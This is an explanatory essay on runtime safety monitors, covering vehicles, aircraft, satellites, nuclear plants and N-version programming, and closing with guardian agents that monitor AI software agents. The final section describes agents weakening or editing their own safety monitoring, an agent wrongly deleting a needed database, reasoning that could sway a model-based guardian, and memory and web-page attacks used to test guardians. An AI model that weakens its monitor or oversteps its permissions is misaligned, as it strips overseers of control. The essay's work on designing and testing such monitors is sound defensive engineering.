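An experimental design called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. If an aircraft were close to both a hill and a forbidden zone, it would avoid the hill and might enter the zone. A single system that knows about both limits could look for a manoeuvre that respects both. The US Air Force's Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System does this for the ground and other aircraft, so that it doesn't avoid another aircraft by flying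 into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues note that integrating the functions is much more expensive and takes longer. Keeping them separate shifts more of the verification work to the decision logic, which has to set the priorities correctly for every combination of dangers.

### Doer and checker in automated driving

In automated driving, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University is a prominent advocate of the doer/checker pattern. The doer drives the car, and the checker tests whether the doer's actions are safe. If the checker finds a problem, the car needs a fallback, which may be a simple stop or, as in Simplex, another controller.

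The pattern assumes that software can be certified to a lower safety level if a monitor catches its dangerous mistakes. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. The software that drives the car would normally need one of the highest, because its mistakes can kill. But if a monitor reliably detects every dangerous command, a mistake by the driving software causes only a delay. Törngren and colleagues explain that the monitor is then responsible for detecting violations, so engineers can assign the driving software a lower level.

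They add that a second copy of the driving software would not achieve this, because it would be just as hard to certify as the first.

Their own design has a "nominal channel" that drives the car and a simpler "safety supervisor" with its own sensing, planning and control. The supervisor can't complete a journey, but it can make an emergency stop or bring the car to the side of the road. It is meant mainly for hardware failures and software faults in the nominal channel. Depending on how engineers divide the work, it may also need to cover perception that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a detector that misses a person in dark clothing.

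If the supervisor fails, the car must also stop at a safe place, even though the nominal channel still works. Otherwise that channel, a doer with a low integrity level, would be driving unchecked. Stopping in these cases makes the car less available, and a cautious checker reduces availability further. Törngren and colleagues cite a suggestion by Koopman and colleagues that accepting this loss for safety might be the first step towards bringing such vehicles to market.

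### When the checker also needs learned perception

The premise holds easily for a car approaching a wall. The checker needs only a distance, a speed and a few lines of arithmetic, all of which engineers can develop to the highest level. But the formula takes the distance as given, and on a real road the system must first determine which objects matter and how far away they are.

If the checker relies on a neural network, separating it from the doer moves the certification problem to the checker without reducing it. The checker must meet the strictest requirement, and engineers don't know how to verify a neural network to that level. Holding the doer to a lower level is then unjustified, because the doer's mistakes are harmless only if the checker works. A perception monitor can find some of the network's errors, but it would also have to meet the strictest level.

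The backup controller has a similar difficulty. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Synergistic Redundancy* that Simplex assumes a safety controller that can operate the vehicle by itself. Nobody had managed to build one for an autonomous car without largely reproducing the driving software.

Their design, a predecessor of the Synergistic Simplex experiments with the parked obstacle, gives the safety layer a smaller task. A mission layer, which may contain many neural networks, drives the car to its destination. The safety layer just has to bring the car to a safe state, and it contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify. The two layers can run on separate computers, on separate processor cores, or under a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines.

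The design works because avoiding a collision requires less perception than driving does. Neural networks for driving usually find an object and classify it in one step, so a classification problem can cause them to miss the object. To brake for Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, a car needed to detect only that something solid was in its way. Bansal and colleagues therefore use a conventional algorithm that groups laser measurements into obstacles without identifying them.

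Engineers have to list what each algorithm in the safety layer can do, what it guarantees and under which conditions the guarantee holds. A laser algorithm might be guaranteed to find every obstacle above a certain size, but only up to a certain distance. The safety layer has to monitor these conditions too. If the car is going too fast to stop within the guaranteed distance, it has to slow down even when the road looks empty.

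Bansal and colleagues paired this layer with Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and made obstacles disappear from Apollo's perception in a simulator. The car behaved safely and predictably as long as it stayed within the stated limits. Because the laser was simulated, the experiment didn't test how well those limits hold in heavy rain or with a dirty lens.

The paper compares its safety layer with Certified Control, in which the driving software must support each proposed action with sensor data that a small checker examines. Certified Control intervenes only if a perception error affects what the car is about to do, so it may interrupt the drive less often than the safety layer. The safety layer runs in parallel with the driving software, so it can report a missed obstacle before the planner has finished its route.

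Neither approach makes the premise hold for every hazard. A laser can't detect that a child at the kerb is about to run, or that a police officer is waving the car to a halt. The checker can carry the higher integrity requirement for solid obstacles, but the doer still has to be good enough on its own to handle hazards that depend on recognising something. Engineers shouldn't lower the doer's integrity level because of a checker that can't detect those hazards.

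### Flight tests of guardrails and learned controllers

Flight control avoids much of this difficulty because instruments measure height, speed and position directly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a runtime assurance system on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for autonomy research. In five flights in September 2024, the system had to enforce limits on altitude, position and g-force while the pilot tried to break them.

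The system, called Guardrails, mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Guardrails predicts this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates the smallest safety margin along it, again called h. It then sets λ = e^(−β × h), where β is a constant. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 20, the backup contributes about 14% of the command. At a margin of 5 it contributes 61%, and at zero it has full control. Calculating λ this way takes less computing than solving an optimisation problem, which helps with an eight-variable model.

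In all 14 tests, the aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits. In one test, the pilot had to remain between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and pushed against both limits, but kept at least some control throughout. The g-force exceeded its limit of 4 by fractions of a g because Guardrails restricted the commanded g-force, which the aircraft briefly overshot. A slightly lower limit on the command would probably prevent this.

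Leaving the pilot some control also had a drawback in the tests. When the pilot kept pushing down near the altitude floor, λ rose and fell and the aircraft bobbed up and down. A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing but take more control away from the pilot. Guardrails also began to act quite far above the floor, which makes it less permissive than Auto GCAS is meant to be.

A hostile pilot is a demanding test, and Guardrails doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands. But a person flew the X-62 in these tests, although AI can fly it too. A neural network might behave in ways a person wouldn't, such as reversing its commands many times a second, and the simplified model of the aircraft might be less accurate then.

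In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe flying a learned controller on a small satellite. They trained a neural network by trial and error in simulation to choose where the satellite should point. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the satellite's control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands, so a runtime monitor did not have to catch it in orbit.

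In orbit, the network turned the sensor away as the Sun approached and kept the required distance. The team also used the flight data to evaluate BetterNet, a watchdog that predicts from the network's internal activations whether the network will meet both requirements. Its prediction began to worsen after about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

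A warning almost six minutes ahead is useful, but in this case the satellite was correctly giving up its target to avoid the Sun. Switching to a backup controller in response to the warning would have been unnecessary for safety. Operators can use the watchdog to learn that the satellite will miss its target, but the decision to intervene should depend on the angle to the Sun.

Hobbs and colleagues designed their framework with guardrails that enforce such limits, but left the analysis of the guardrails' performance to a later publication. Their published results show a learned controller staying within a safety limit in orbit, and the X-62 flights show a guardrail enforcing its limits on a pilot. Neither shows a guardrail correcting a dangerous command from a learned controller in flight.

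## How much risk an independent monitor removes

Suppose the software of a delivery robot creates a hazard once in 10,000 hours on average, its monitor misses 1% of hazards, and every missed hazard causes an accident. If the misses have nothing to do with the causes of the hazards, the accident rate is:

0.0001 × 0.01 = 1 in a million per hour

Now suppose that 5% of the hazards have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a dirty lens on a scanner that both use. The monitor misses all of these and 1% of the rest:

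0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 5.95 in a million per hour

The monitor still prevents 94% of the accidents, but the rate is almost six times what simple multiplication gives.

| Hazards that defeat both | Other hazards the monitor misses | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1% | 5.95 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 5.10 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.99 |

Reducing the shared causes from 5% to 1% lowers the rate by two-thirds, whereas a monitor that misses a tenth as many of the other hazards lowers it by only 14%.

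Multiplying would be correct if the miss rate were measured on hazards that this robot's software creates. Engineers usually measure it with staged hazards, such as a dummy pushed into the robot's path, and these are unlikely to include the shared causes in the right proportion. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would need more than a year to produce 100 real hazards, of which about five would have a shared cause. The problem is far worse for life-critical software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs.

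### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Much of the evidence on joint failures comes from N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write programs for the same task and a voter picks the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

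Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor based on up to 100 radar echoes. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

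Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

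Voting still reduced failures. In the later figures, an average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs and an average group of three failed on about 0.004%, making the group roughly 18 times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, a group would have been about 600 times as reliable as a single program.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with the limited precision of a computer. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities, so they weren't typical of just one.

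#### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They considered its development process too casual, its testing inadequate and its task too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which they had found very few identical faults.

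Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than the programs in any of the critics' experiments that had published failure rates. Knight and Leveson's specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmers. The critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and variables, which left less room for diversity. Counting identical faults is also the wrong measure, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The critics had not tested whether failures were independent.

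In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA team led by David Eckhardt used 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This answers the complaint about the development process fairly well, although these programs also came from universities rather than industry.

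Mark Joseph raised another objection, that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority make similar errors, because otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer when one is needed has failed. Their reply holds for an aircraft's flight controls, but a train can usually stop when its computers disagree.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the failures were not independent for this task, not that diversity is useless. Their tenfold excess of joint failures does not apply directly to a safety monitor, which has a different and simpler task than the software it watches. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how language models have recently revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions cheap to produce. But models can share mistakes, just as students do.

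### Why separate work doesn't produce separate failures

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation of why two programs tend to fail on the same inputs even when their programmers work separately. Some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, both programs fail on 1 in 10,000. But suppose that 90% of inputs are so easy that neither program ever fails, and on the remaining 10% each fails one time in ten. Each program still fails on 1% of all inputs, but both now fail on:

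0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of the difficulties

The covariance measures how much the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In the example it is 9 in 10,000, nine times the product. Testing each program separately does not give an estimate of the covariance.

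A designer can do better than independence if the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, because the covariance in the formula is then negative. For example, darkness is hard for a camera but not for a laser scanner, and a glass door can be hard for the scanner but not for a sonar. It therefore matters more that different situations are hard for the monitor and the main system than that different teams wrote their code.

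### What nuclear regulators accept as diversity

Regulators have to judge pairs of systems whose covariance nobody knows. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) states the common position of eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries. It requires "functional diversity" whenever possible, in which two systems pursue the same safety goal by different means. For example, one might shut the reactor down in response to its temperature and the other in response to its pressure. An event that is hard to recognise from the temperature may be obvious from the pressure.

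The task force also looks for differences in how the systems were developed. Its list of good practice includes separate teams with no direct communication, different programming languages, compilers, operating systems and hardware, and separate verification. The applicant must then analyse whatever the systems still have in common. If two otherwise different systems use the same model of sensor with built-in software, a mistake in that software can make both fail.

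All this is evidence about causes. The task force acknowledges that there is no precise way to confirm how many joint failures diversity prevents, and that its guidance rests mostly on engineering judgement. It therefore limits what applicants may conclude:

- They may not assume that the failure probability of a pair is the product of the two separate ones.
- They may not combine several weak systems, such as four that each fail one time in ten, in place of one that fails one time in 10,000.
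- They may not use diversity to make up for missing evidence that each system meets its own specification.

The task force treats any claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands with "extreme caution", even for a single software-based system. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes part in the task force's meetings and publishes the document as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for its own regulatory use.

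If a plant needs two diverse safety systems and one is computer-based, the task force recommends considering a simple second system without a computer. This avoids software mistakes in the second system, and its simplicity also allows a different kind of calculation.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

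Littlewood and Rushby ask how likely it is that the simple system is perfect. By this they mean that its design will never cause a dangerous failure, however long it operates. They leave out broken hardware, which engineers can estimate separately. If A is the complex system and B the simple one, the argument has four steps:

1. The pair fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
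3. The chance that the pair fails is then at most the chance that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect on all demands alike. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail, but it cannot make B imperfect. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities may be multiplied.

P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The number for B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, not the share of hazards it misses. A 1% chance of imperfection means being 99% sure that the monitor never misses a hazard. A monitor that misses 1% of hazards is certainly imperfect, so the formula shows no reduction in risk from using it.

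#### Doubts that affect both systems

Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them can be connected. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts in a separate term, C, and assume that both systems fail if they prove justified:

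P(pair fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They consider 1 in 100,000 a plausible value for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failures and 1 in 100 for B's imperfection. Multiplying the last two and adding C gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both A and B to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

The formula for a monitor is similar, but it uses rates per hour, and its added term covers mechanisms the monitor shares with the system it monitors, such as sensors. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, but shared causes make both the robot and its monitor fail in 5% of hazards. The bound is then about 5.1 accidents per million hours, almost all from the shared causes.

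#### Evidence for perfection

Testing can support A's estimated probability of failure. According to the nuclear task force, about 50,000 realistic, randomly chosen tests without a failure support a claim, with 99% confidence, that this probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The probability of imperfection needs other evidence, because no number of successful tests can rule out a fault that the next test would reveal.

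Littlewood and Rushby want a formal specification, strong grounds for believing that it captures the real safety requirements, and a proof that the software meets it. The software must also pass every test, because a single failure disproves perfection and the engineers must then replace the whole channel. The assessor also has to consider what the proof leaves out and whether the proof tools are sound. On this basis, they consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they acknowledge that in 2012 nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

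The multiplication is sound, but the argument's weak point is that one of the numbers is an expert's degree of belief, which no one can check by counting failures. Perfection is also a demanding standard. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Neither version helps much with a monitor that relies on a neural network to recognise people, because such a monitor will almost certainly make some mistakes.

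The argument also depends on the monitor checking the right properties. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) sees little benefit in checking critical software against its own detailed requirements, because such software usually meets them and the mistakes are often in the requirements. A monitor should check the claims that the whole system's safety case depends on.

### The cost of spurious interventions

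Needless stops can cause accidents, so a calculation that counts only missed hazards can overstate a monitor's benefit. The delivery robot's monitor reduces accidents from 100 to about 6 per million hours, but suppose it also stops the robot needlessly once every 100 hours, or 10,000 times per million hours. If one in 1,000 of those stops causes an equally serious accident, for example because a cyclist runs into the robot, the monitor causes 10 accidents and prevents about 94. If one in 100 does, the monitor causes 100 accidents, and the robot would be safer without it.

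Hazards are rare, so a monitor has few opportunities to miss one, but it can intervene needlessly at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count both kinds of error, weighting each by how serious its consequences are. They estimate that a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect is good enough to reduce missed hazards substantially. Where needless interventions are dangerous, the chance that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that it would rarely intervene needlessly even with such a flaw.

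An American Airlines flight in May 1997 shows how dangerous a monitor's false alarm can be. The Airbus A300 had stalled several times and was rolling violently. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection, so it triggered a reset. The reset blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while as they were trying to regain control. The monitor's code applied its rule correctly, but the rule was a poor indicator of a faulty connection, so proving the code correct would not have prevented the reset.

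Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels, but its warnings could reach the crew only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. A false alarm would also have done little harm here, because the pilots would only have had to check the fuel system.

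### When the monitored system learns

All these calculations use a fixed miss rate for the monitor, but the rate depends on which hazards the monitored system creates, and training that system further can change those hazards. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli investigated this effect in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022).

Researchers trained a neural network to drive and saved it at five stages of training. They paired every version with the same monitor, which used a laser scanner that the network did not use and braked for obstacles without any machine learning. Each version of the network drove 2,400 test scenarios. The researchers then replayed every drive that had ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The monitor's "coverage" is the share of these crashes that it prevented.

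| Traffic | Measure | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Normal | Coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Normal | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

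The network by itself became much safer between the two versions, but the car with the monitor became slightly less safe in normal traffic and 18% less safe in heavier traffic. An engineer who had measured the coverage with version 2 and assumed it still held for version 5 would have underestimated the average crash rate across all traffic levels by 39%.

Coverage can fall without causing more accidents. Suppose a car creates 100 hazards and its monitor misses 10. If training removes 80 of the hazards that the monitor would have caught, coverage drops from 90% to 50%, but there are still 10 accidents. Something close to this happened in normal traffic, where almost all of the improvement was in crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. In heavier traffic, the network also caused more of the crashes that the monitor could not prevent.

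Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that this can happen, not as an estimate of how often. Their simulated car crashed every few kilometres at best, and they did not let unnecessary braking cause accidents. For a mature car, the effect could be smaller or larger. Either way, engineers can't reuse an old coverage figure for a retrained system and have to test the combination again. A perfect monitor would avoid the problem because it would catch every hazard whatever the network had learned, but a monitor that detects traffic by laser is unlikely to be perfect.

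Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using a monitor's alarms as training data would reduce the monitor's coverage further. It probably would, because the network would learn to handle the cases that the monitor already detects. Ferreira and colleagues recommend retraining a perception network on data that its monitor has flagged as unsafe, and expect this to make the system safer in the long run. The retraining probably does reduce the number of hazards, even if the monitor detects a smaller share of those that remain.

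*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) examines a learned controller with a "shield", a monitor that uses a model of the vehicle to block unsafe actions. In simulations with weaker brakes or a heavier vehicle, the original shield failed to prevent collisions because its model no longer matched the vehicle. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions, even without retraining the controller.

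*EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts collisions from signals inside several modules of a driving system. An automated process repeatedly selects informative scenarios and uses them to refine the monitor, which could help it keep up with changes to the driving system. However, the monitor depends on that system's internal signals, and because each refinement changes the monitor, engineers have to measure its miss rate again each time.

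## Guardian agents for AI software agents

An AI software agent is a language model with access to software tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a database command or an e-mail to send. An ordinary program, the harness, executes the call and returns the result, and the model then decides on the next step. Such an agent can delete a company's data through tool calls alone, so its monitor has to check those calls instead of the speeds and distances that a monitor for a physical machine checks.

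Companies now sell monitors of this kind as "guardian agents". The guardian agent that Fox and Das designed for medical decisions applied explicit rules, but the new ones are often language models themselves. Much of the current vocabulary comes from Gartner, a consultancy that advises companies on buying technology. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* defines guardian agents as "AI designed to monitor other AI". Gartner (2025) distinguishes three roles. Reviewers check AI output for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track actions so that a person or another AI can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions while the agent is working. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Gartner published its first market guide to these products in February 2026.

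Gartner uses the term "guardian agents" to describe a market that covers much more than safety. Gartner's examples include helping a bank customer find the best loan and checking that a teenager has arrived safely by car. Of the guardian types, only the protector clearly qualifies as a safety monitor, because it can intervene. The definition is also too narrow in requiring the guardian to be AI, since a fixed rule may protect a database better.

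### Independence without separate machinery

The three kinds of independence have close equivalents in software:

| Kind of independence | What the guardian needs | How a design can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Its own process and its own credentials | The agent can stop the guardian or reach the database without it |
| Software | Fixed rules or a different model | The agent's own model approves its calls |
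| Sensing | Its own access to logs, approvals and backups | The guardian reads only the agent's account of them |

Some guardians run inside the agent's harness. AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, intercepts the function that carries out each step in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. AgentSpec has its own rules but runs in the same process as the harness, so a crash stops both.

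A gateway is more separate because it sits on the network between the harness and the tools, and every call has to pass through it. *guardscope* (2026) lists about a dozen such products. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, applies fixed policy rules to every tool call. Cloud providers can also enforce the rules inside their own services. Microsoft's Agent 365 does this for tool servers that a company has registered, so unregistered servers need some other control.

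A gateway protects the database only if the agent cannot connect to the database directly. The gateway should therefore hold the database password, and the agent should not have a copy. This serves the same purpose as giving a vehicle's safety monitor its own connection to the brakes.

The guardian also needs protection from changes by the agent it monitors. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. An agent can do this whenever its credentials let it edit the guardian's rules, settings or logs. Read access is less dangerous than write access. The agent doesn't need a hostile purpose, since it may treat a guardian that blocks its task as just another obstacle. In Houtermans' chemical pump, the memory protection unit stops the controller from writing to the monitor's safety output. For a software agent, file permissions and separate accounts have to provide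 this protection. This is harder when the agent's work is to maintain the company's software, because the guardian is part of that software. Changes to the guardian then need approval from a person or system outside the agent's control.

### Following one risky tool call

Suppose a company's server has almost run out of disk space and an agent has to free some. The agent finds a database named "orders_old", concludes that nobody uses it, and issues a call to delete it. But the billing program reads this database once a month.

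A rule-based guardian might allow the deletion only under two conditions:

1. A person has approved the deletion of this particular database.
2. A backup less than an hour old exists.

The guardian looks up the approval in the company's ticket system and the backup in the backup system. If either is missing, it blocks the call, whatever reasons the agent gives. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates a similar arrangement for an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent can request six operations, including validating an approval, creating a checkpoint and making destructive repairs. A monitor checks whether each operation is allowed at that point in the sequence. The monitor relies on facts that don't come from the language model, so the model can't get an operation allowed by writing that someone has approved it. The demonstration consisted of only four runs with a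 small model, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how often it fails.

However, if a manager approved the deletion by mistake and a backup exists, both conditions are met and the rule allows the database to be deleted. The backup makes the mistake reversible, but the rule includes no check for whether billing still needs the data.

An AI software agent trying to free disk space might propose deleting a database, with a note that nobody uses it. A model-based guardian receives the original task, the proposed call and the company's policy, and judges whether the deletion is a reasonable way to free space. If the guardian can query the database's access log, it may find that last month's billing run used the database, and object. If it has only the agent's note, it will probably approve the deletion. A better model would not help much, because the note doesn't mention the billing run.

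The two checks work well in sequence. The rule takes milliseconds and stops calls that always need approval, and the model checks the rest. A half-minute delay hardly matters before a deletion, but it would be far too long for a robot about to hit someone.

The facts can also change between the check and the deletion. Another program might start using the database in those few seconds, so the guardian should check again right before the call takes effect. It then has to decide which changes matter, because blocking the call after any change would produce many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies this problem for agents that manage infrastructure.

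### Actions, history and reasoning

A guardian that receives one tool call at a time has little basis for judging it. Copying a customer list and e-mailing an outside address may each be routine, but the first followed by the second may be a data leak. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, therefore compares a "myopic" monitor, which judges each message separately, with a "guardian agent" that keeps the full history of each agent's messages. Both are language models that return a suspicion score. The history gives the guardian more information without making it share more components with the agent, although the agent still writes the messages.

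Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a mistake before it does any damage. In the database example, the tool call contains only the name, but the reasoning might include the sentence "The name ends in 'old', so nobody needs it". The guardian can then check that assumption.

One reason for caution is that a model can be wrong without any sign of doubt in what it writes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined 2,017 reasoning errors that four open models made on mathematics problems. The models' average reported confidence at the first error was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. On a measure of how well this confidence separated wrong steps from sound ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.500 and 0.561. The models were small, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, so these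 figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

The second problem is that the agent's reasoning may persuade a guardian that is also a language model. A fluent explanation of why the deletion is harmless could make the guardian more lenient, whereas no explanation can change a laser scanner's distance measurement. One solution is to use the reasoning only to add restrictions. The guardian can then check an action more closely if the reasoning is worrying, but it still requires the approval or the backup however reassuring the reasoning is.

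A guardian can also compare what the agent writes with what the computer does. AgentSight, described in *guardscope*, intercepts traffic to and from the language model and separately records events in the operating system's kernel, the core program through which other programs open files and start processes. It then matches the two streams. If the agent reports that it only listed some files but the kernel events include a deletion, the guardian has evidence that didn't come from the agent.

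### Fixed rules in practice

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested rules with three parts: a triggering event, conditions to check, and an intervention. The intervention may stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action, or ask the language model to reconsider.

In one experiment, an agent that writes and runs code received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent planned to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the rest, 58 did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91%. Most of the misses were programs that leak information indirectly, of which the rules flagged 3 of 25. Such leaks are hard to recognise from a list of forbidden commands because they depend on how the whole program behaves.

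The rules also raised false alarms. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and allowed those to run, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary even though every instruction was meant to be risky. The agent itself refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the experiment did not test whether the rules would stop such a deletion, which is the evidence the database example needs.

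In a second experiment, an agent controlled a robot arm. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none of them, but it also completed slightly fewer safe tasks (54.3% instead of 58.6%). Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run of the agent.

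Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from examples caught 87% of the risky code in new cases. Some of the generated rules were too narrow and covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. Another was too broad and banned the robot from pouring anything, even water for plants. Both mistakes are easy to find by reading the rules, which is an advantage over a model whose judgement nobody can read.

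A rule can run quickly without being useful. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that took a median of 7 microseconds per run and made the agent withhold doubtful answers. In one test, 100 of the 186 answers it withheld would have been wrong, while withholding 186 at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. A check for malformed tool calls worked well in another test, where 85% of the answers it stopped were wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall. A check on numbers did badly, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as results. The monitor also could not detect an invented result when the agent had never called a tool, because there was no real result to compare it with.

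General-purpose rules have a similar problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a replay of recorded agent runs in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70% of the successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, a rate that would interrupt nearly a third of a company's routine agent work. Rules seem to work best when the harm is visible in the command itself, such as an unapproved deletion, and worst when it depends on whether a statement is true.

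### A guardian that reasons about policy

ShieldAgent uses a language model to apply rules that are too varied for simple pattern matching. It first extracts rules from policy documents, translates them into formal logic and groups them by the actions they concern. When the monitored agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and collects evidence on whether their conditions hold. It then runs a formal check and estimates how likely compliance is with the action and without it. ShieldAgent flags the action if it lowers that likelihood too much.

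Chen, Kang and Li (2025) tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of web agents in six environments, including an online shop and a code repository. They produced the unsafe runs with two attacks, one on the agent's memory and one on the web pages it visited. The table gives averages over the two attacks.

| Guardian | Correct verdicts | Harmless runs flagged | Violated rules identified | Time per sample |
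|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 75% | 7% | 32% | 6.5 s |
| GPT-4o checking rule by rule | 82% | 17% | 72% | 78 s |
| GuardAgent, an earlier model-based guardian | 83% | 13% | 63% | 61 s |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 5% | 90% | 32 s |

Checking every rule separately finds more violations than asking one general question, but each extra rule adds to the risk of a false alarm. ShieldAgent reduces the risk by checking only the rules that concern the proposed action.

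Most of the guardians did somewhat better when the attack was on a web page than when it was in the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues explain that a guardian can observe the page from outside but cannot see the agent's internal configuration. For ShieldAgent the difference was small, 91.7% against 90.4%, so being unable to see the agent's memory did not seriously hurt its performance on this test.

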